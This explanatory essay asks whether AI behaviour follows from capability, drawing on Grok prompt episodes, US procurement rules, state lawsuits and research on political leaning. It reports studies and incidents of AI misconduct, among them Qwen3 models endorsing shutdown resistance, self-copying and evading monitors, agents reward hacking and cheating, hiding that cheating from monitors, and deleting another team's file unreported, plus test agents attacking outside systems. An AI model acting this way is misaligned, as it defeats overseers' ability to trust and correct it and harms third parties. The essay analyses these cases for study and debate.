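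At that false-alarm rate, an auditor who ran the test every week for a year would have about a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold would lower that chance. Levin and colleagues also found that even typing errors in a system prompt could produce a detectable change. A positive result therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot's politics have moved, and somebody still has to read the answers to find out.

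Kröger and Barkett changed only the system prompt and kept the model fixed. On a live product, new weights or different search results could presumably trigger the alarm too, and the test would not show which of the three was responsible. It also can't show whether a change was approved or accidental.

In 2025, the test should have easily detected the instruction about South Africa because it affected so many replies, but only on the right day, since the replies about South Africa had largely stopped by the next one. The July instructions were in force for less than a day and, according to xAI, only on X, so an auditor putting polite questions to the private chatbot would have found nothing. The method is better suited to lasting changes, such as the drift in Grok's political answers that The New York Times measured.

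### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order on the AI models that US federal agencies buy. It describes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. This is evidently Gemini, though the order doesn't name it. The order doesn't mention that Grok had praised Hitler two weeks earlier.

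Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles: truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy, and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them. A company can meet the disclosure condition by revealing its system prompt, among other documents. A chatbot with a political slant could therefore comply if its maker was open about the slant.

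Because the neutrality principle includes the word "intentionally", whether a change breaks it depends partly on whether the change was deliberate. An approved instruction to favour one party would break the principle if the company hid it. An accidental instruction would not, however bad the replies, though they could still fail the truth-seeking principle. It is unclear whether a rogue employee's edit counts as the developer's intention.

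*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance the government's budget office issued that December, requires less than the order might suggest. Agencies must obtain four things from every seller: a policy on acceptable use, a summary document such as a model card, materials for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that thinks it needs more may request further items, including system prompts. The guidance covers image generators, the kind of product behind the order's main example, only where an agency finds that practicable.

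Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) put the guidance into force on 8 May with a standard contract clause. Sellers must support independent testing and checks for drift, and notify the department of model updates. The 2025 episodes make it important to settle whether a new line in a system prompt counts as a model update.

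Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Lawfare observed, however, that the administration had still taken no action to impose them.

### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

The two state lawsuits of 23 November 2026 are about missing safeguards. Grok offered image generation and editing to all users from December 2025, and by January people were using it to make realistic sexualised pictures of real women. Researchers warned that some of the pictures appeared to show children. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. In its complaint, the state claims that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", as Rankin reports for the Associated Press. Oregon's attorney general accuses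 the company of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026).

Both states are suing under consumer protection law, and Virginia also alleges that X made misleading statements in January about having fixed the problem. The company, now SpaceXSI, replied that such material is abhorrent and has no place on its products. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it takes action against their accounts and notifies the police.

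In this reply, xAI blames users, whereas in February and May 2025 it blamed an employee. This leaves the states' main allegation largely unanswered, because xAI still decided how easily Grok would do what those users asked.

Virginia's evidence includes Grok's published prompts, which contained an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that a person is underage. These lines support the claim of a deliberate choice, since someone at the company wrote and published them. They are weaker evidence about the safeguards as a whole, which could have included filters not described in the prompts. If the lines come from the GitHub collection, which xAI last updated in November 2025, before the December launch, the prompt may have changed by the time users made the pictures.

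The use of these prompts in court may also discourage other companies from publishing theirs. Google and OpenAI have published much less that an attorney general could quote. But a lawsuit can also compel a company to hand over internal messages, edit histories and test results, which would show whether someone approved a change. No outsider had these records for any of the 2025 episodes.

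## Whether behaviour can be predicted from capability

One good case is enough to support step 4 of the argument, that behaviour can change greatly without any change in capability. The edit of May 2025 is probably such a case, but anyone who relies on it has to trust xAI's claim that nothing else about Grok changed. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, provide cases that don't require trusting a company.

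Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios in which an AI system might resist shutdown, copy itself, deceive people or evade monitoring. Each scenario ended with one of two instructions. The first told the model to prioritise completing its task without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The second forbade deception, copying and resistance to shutdown. Another model judged the answers. The 30-billion-parameter Instruct version proposed or endorsed resistance, copying, deception or evasion in 82 per cent of its answers under the first instruction and in 3 per cent under the second.

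The model had the same weights both times, so its capability was the same. It was giving written answers to invented situations, and its instructions called fairly openly for the behaviour it showed, but step 4 doesn't require a subtler effect.

Step 5 is the general claim that the behaviour of later models cannot be predicted from a capability trend, so no single case can establish it. One day of Grok's behaviour in July 2025 does not refute a link between capability and behaviour, just as one man who smokes until he is ninety-five does not refute the link between smoking and early death. Supporting step 5 requires evidence from many models, made by several developers, that a model's capability is a poor predictor of its behaviour.

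### What a law of behaviour would need

The best-known capability trends are *scaling laws*, which relate the computing power used in training to a model's *loss*. As a model reads a text it has not seen before, it gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss followed a simple formula:

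loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, provided the developer divides it well between a bigger model and more data. It is measured in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is the work a computer does in a day at a million billion operations a second. C₀ is a constant of about 310 million petaflop-days. The table applies the formula to three training runs. Its last column is e to the power of minus the loss, which is a kind of average probability that the model assigns to the right token.

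| Training compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Some of the trends Kaplan and colleagues found held over a range of more than ten-million-fold. Later work supports the general pattern, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) says similar equations fit test loss well over several orders of magnitude. The textbook version usually adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that slopes differ between settings, so a scaling law describes the settings in which it was measured and is not a universal theorem.

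Loss is a very indirect measure of practical ability, but some practical abilities have also followed fairly smooth trends. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months.

Scaling laws work partly because the loss hardly depends on many of the developer's decisions besides scale. Kaplan and colleagues compared models with the same number of weights but very different shapes, and one with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48. By contrast, a developer could make a chatbot at any scale go from rarely volunteering political opinions to doing so very often by adding a sentence to the system prompt.

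A law of behaviour would also need a stable measure. Two people who calculate a model's loss on the same text should get the same number, but tests of political leaning are much less reliable. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, which turns agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions into one score for economics and another for social questions. They sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and similar details. Most models scored on the libertarian left on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all affected the scores substantially. Asking a model to reason in its own words before choosing an answer also changed the scores.

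This kind of test can even produce a trend where none exists. Random guesses on the Political Compass Test average out to the centre, so a model that barely understands the questions looks moderate. Suppose two models would each score −5 on economics if they responded to every question's content. The small one responds to the content of a fifth of the questions and the large one to nine-tenths, and both guess the rest. Their expected scores are −1 and −4.5. A chart of score against size would seem to show models moving left as they grow, when only their understanding of the questions had improved. For this reason, Debevc and colleagues warn against reading the near-centre scores of their smallest models as centrism.

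The remaining requirement is to hold the developer's choices fixed. Researchers can do this by training models of several sizes in the same way. A law found from such models might be very useful to a company that kept the same training methods and instructions, but an outsider would need to know what those were and whether the company would soon change them.

### Extreme cases and stable behaviour

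People know about the Grok and Gemini episodes because they were extreme. Reporters don't cover a chatbot that gives a baseball player's statistics and adds nothing else. Someone who predicted every day in 2025 that Grok would not praise Hitler that day would almost always have been right, even without knowing anything about prompts.

This objection is fair against treating the episodes as typical, but the evidence for large changes no longer depends on screenshots. The New York Times and Timoneda both put fixed questions to Grok many times, and its ordinary answers changed a great deal with the prompt or the user. The objection is also weaker for anyone concerned with rare failures. A forecast that is right almost every day of the year would still have missed 8 July, and Grok's test scores would not have improved it.

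Another objection is that each model may have a stable core of behaviour that follows a trend even if the rest doesn't. All six chatbots in Timoneda's study condemned Nazism to every kind of user. Models can also resist instructions. In the tests by Debevc and colleagues, larger models generally took on political roles more distinctly, but most models failed to become more authoritarian on social questions when told to play a left-wing authoritarian. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) describes a method for increasing the influence of a system prompt. Models needed a much higher setting to imitate someone of low ability than to follow ordinary instructions, apparently because their training had rewarded correct answers.

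Some behaviour may be predictable from capability. Nearly every developer wants accurate answers, and accuracy depends heavily on ability, so more capable chatbots will probably give more accurate answers in most products. Step 5 is too strong if it covers such behaviour.

But resistance to users is different from resistance to the developer. Timoneda varied only the users. A year earlier, a version of Grok with different instructions in its prompt had praised Hitler. Work on emergent misalignment suggests that further training may also change behaviour that a system prompt can't. If a model resists playing dumb because its training rewarded correct answers, that resistance comes from a developer's choice.

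### Whether more capable models move further

A more capable model may follow instructions more exactly. If so, capability might predict how much a change of instructions can alter a model's behaviour, but it would not predict what the resulting behaviour will be.

Several results suggest that larger models are easier to steer. Debevc's team found clearer political roles in larger models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model with at least 70 billion weights moved towards the libertarian left when given a libertarian-left persona, whereas some smaller models gave mixed answers on economics. Right-wing authoritarian cues moved models of all sizes in the intended direction. The paper says it tested too few models to draw a general conclusion about scale. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* also found that larger models were easier to steer before its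 method was applied.

A similar difference appears in one fine-tuning experiment on *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on tasks where cheating did little harm raised successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. Cheating spread further in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the cheating spread only to tasks much like those used in training.

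Hoscilowicz's results are more mixed. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's rates of bad answers under the permissive and restrictive instructions. Base models have had only pre-training, Instruct models have also been trained to follow instructions, and Thinking models have been trained to reason at greater length.

| Version of Qwen3 | Gap with 4 billion weights | Gap with 30 billion weights |
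|---|---|---|
| Base | 42 | 35 |
| Instruct | 68 | 79 |
| Thinking | 72 | 69 |

Only the Instruct gap grew with model size. The percentages suggest about 70 scored answers per condition for the Instruct and Thinking models, so the Instruct gap grew by eight answers and the Thinking gap shrank by two. Hoscilowicz advises against making much of small differences, and even the eight answers could well be chance. The effect of later training is much clearer, since the Instruct model's gap was more than twice the Base model's when both had 30 billion weights.

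The evidence leans towards larger changes in behaviour in larger models, at least once they have learned to follow instructions. A firm law relating the two would be useful, but most of step 5 would still hold, because knowing that a more capable model can adopt a wider range of behaviours convincingly doesn't help anyone predict which of them its developer will choose.

Greater capability might also prevent accidents like Gemini's, since a better rewriter should detect when a request calls for historical accuracy. But the same model might follow a deliberately slanted instruction more thoroughly, so whether capability improved the product's behaviour would depend on what the developer wanted.

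### From speech to action

Grok's replies and Gemini's pictures were speech, in a broad sense. An AI agent has to finish a job within set permissions, so its behaviour might depend more on its competence and less on the tone its developer chose. Evidence about chatbots on X isn't enough to tell whether this is true.

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

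| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top mean little. With 25 scenarios, an agent that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4 per cent. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The difference between 8 and 51 per cent is much too large to come from one or two scenarios.

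These models differ in ability, training and age, so the table can't show why Grok 4.7 cheated in half its runs. It also can't rule out an effect of capability. A weak agent might cheat more because it can't do the task honestly, or less because it fails to spot the loophole. Google's two extremes could reflect the greater ability of Gemini 4 Neon or a change in how Google trains its models. The fall from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is also hard to attribute, because ability and training can both change between releases.

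The highest cheating rate in the table is nearly 80 times the lowest, although presumably no company wants its agents to cheat. The developers may differ in how hard they work to prevent cheating, or in how well their methods succeed.

A ranking on one kind of conduct doesn't carry over to another, either. Gray Swan also tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two Gemini 4 models did best on that test, with the Claude models close behind. Yet Gemini 4 models had cheated more than the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Behaviour may not be a single quantity that a law could predict.

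#### Comparisons that take ability into account

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* offers a cleaner test than Gray Swan's table because it compares two models with similar ability to find exploits. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, each model found about 35 per cent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about a quarter of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. Both had been trained on exploits, so the difference probably came from differences between the models before that training. This is only one pair of models, but it shows the separation of ability from conduct that step 5 needs, based on what the models did rather than what they said.

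In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British institute AISI compared a larger set of models on cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the task's rules. Another model read the records of each run and flagged attempts to cheat, such as attacking a computer outside the task or searching the web for the solution. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI infers that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour.

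That is the best evidence for step 5 on actions, but the monitor misses some cheating, so the measured rates are minimums. If more capable models hide their cheating better, the measured rates could stay flat even as cheating increased.

The link between capability and resistance to misuse is similarly weak. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science exam with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. In a linear fit, exam scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to the effort the developer put into them. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get round one leading model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get round those of another released six months later.

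Capability can predict behaviour well within each company even when the link across the industry is weak. Suppose one developer's cheating rate falls from 20 to 5 per cent as its models improve, while another's rises from 20 to 35. The average stays at 20, so capability appears to have no effect, though it predicts behaviour well once the developer is known. The results from AISI and Gray Swan are consistent with such a pattern.

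So step 5 is reasonably well supported as a claim about capability alone. Capability combined with a record of a particular developer's practices may predict behaviour much better, as long as those practices don't change.

### A warning, a reassurance or a question of power

People draw very different lessons from the same episodes, and each lesson depends on something the episodes do not supply.

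In *If we can’t control MechaHitler, how will we steer AGI?*, 80,000 Hours presents Grok's July replies as a warning about how little control developers have. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) xAI did not want Grok to praise Hitler, did not foresee that it would and, by 80,000 Hours' account, ended the episode only by going back to an earlier version. 80,000 Hours argues that if a company can accidentally lose control of what a chatbot says, it is hard to trust that company with systems that act on their own. It adds that competition rewards recklessness, so the least careful company sets the level of safety for everyone.

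The added premise is that later systems will do damage that a company can't quickly undo, while companies become no more careful. The events on X in July 2025 can't establish this, but the cheating tests offer some support. In one test, which was misconfigured and impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The warning does not need the further premise that more capable models are harder to steer, and is stronger without it, because in Hoscilowicz's tests the restrictive instruction worked at least as well on the larger Instruct and Thinking models as on the smaller ones.

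The same facts can be reassuring, because they suggest that behaviour which is easily damaged can also be easily repaired. xAI stopped Grok's praise of Hitler within a day by deleting the instructions that had caused it, without retraining the model. Hoscilowicz's restrictive instruction, a sentence or two long, reduced bad answers to a few per cent, and Wang's team at OpenAI repaired a badly trained model with 120 examples. On this view, a developer should prefer such behaviour to behaviour fixed so deeply in the weights that nobody can change it.

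This argument depends on somebody noticing the fault in time, and on the harm ending once the cause is removed. Both conditions were largely true of Grok, because anyone on X could read its replies and complain. They are less likely to hold for agents. The models that AISI caught cheating did not consistently admit it when asked, called it wrong less than half the time, and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning. Correcting an agent's instructions would not bring back the other team's file. In July 2026, according to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test, and agents from the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, when a better prompt could only have prevented later attacks.

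*Grok and the Naked King* takes the episodes as evidence that a chatbot's values depend on who controls it. If a few sentences can change its politics, its values are whatever the person allowed to edit those sentences currently wants them to be. Grok's new answer on threats to civilisation, which appeared after Musk complained about the old one, fits this reading. Better alignment methods would not solve this problem, because they would make the product follow its owner's wishes more exactly.

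The argument also assumes that whoever controls a model can get what they want from it and that nobody can stop them. The first assumption is only partly true of Grok. About a third of its political answers moved left while xAI was trying to correct a left-wing slant, and the company gained nothing from "MechaHitler". Control can also be more widely shared than the argument implies. Hoscilowicz distinguishes steering by a system's builders from steering by attackers, and points out that publishing a model's weights makes both easy. Many businesses that adopt open models never use the controls, so whoever trained the model has already made most of the choices for them. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said in remarks reported by InternetUA that a company hosting an open model for its own staff wants to know that reasonable alignment is built in by default.

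80,000 Hours warns that developers have too little control, while the argument about power is that they have too much. Both can be true of the same company, but the remedies differ. Better testing before release would probably have caught the mistake of July 2025, but it would not stop an owner who liked the results.
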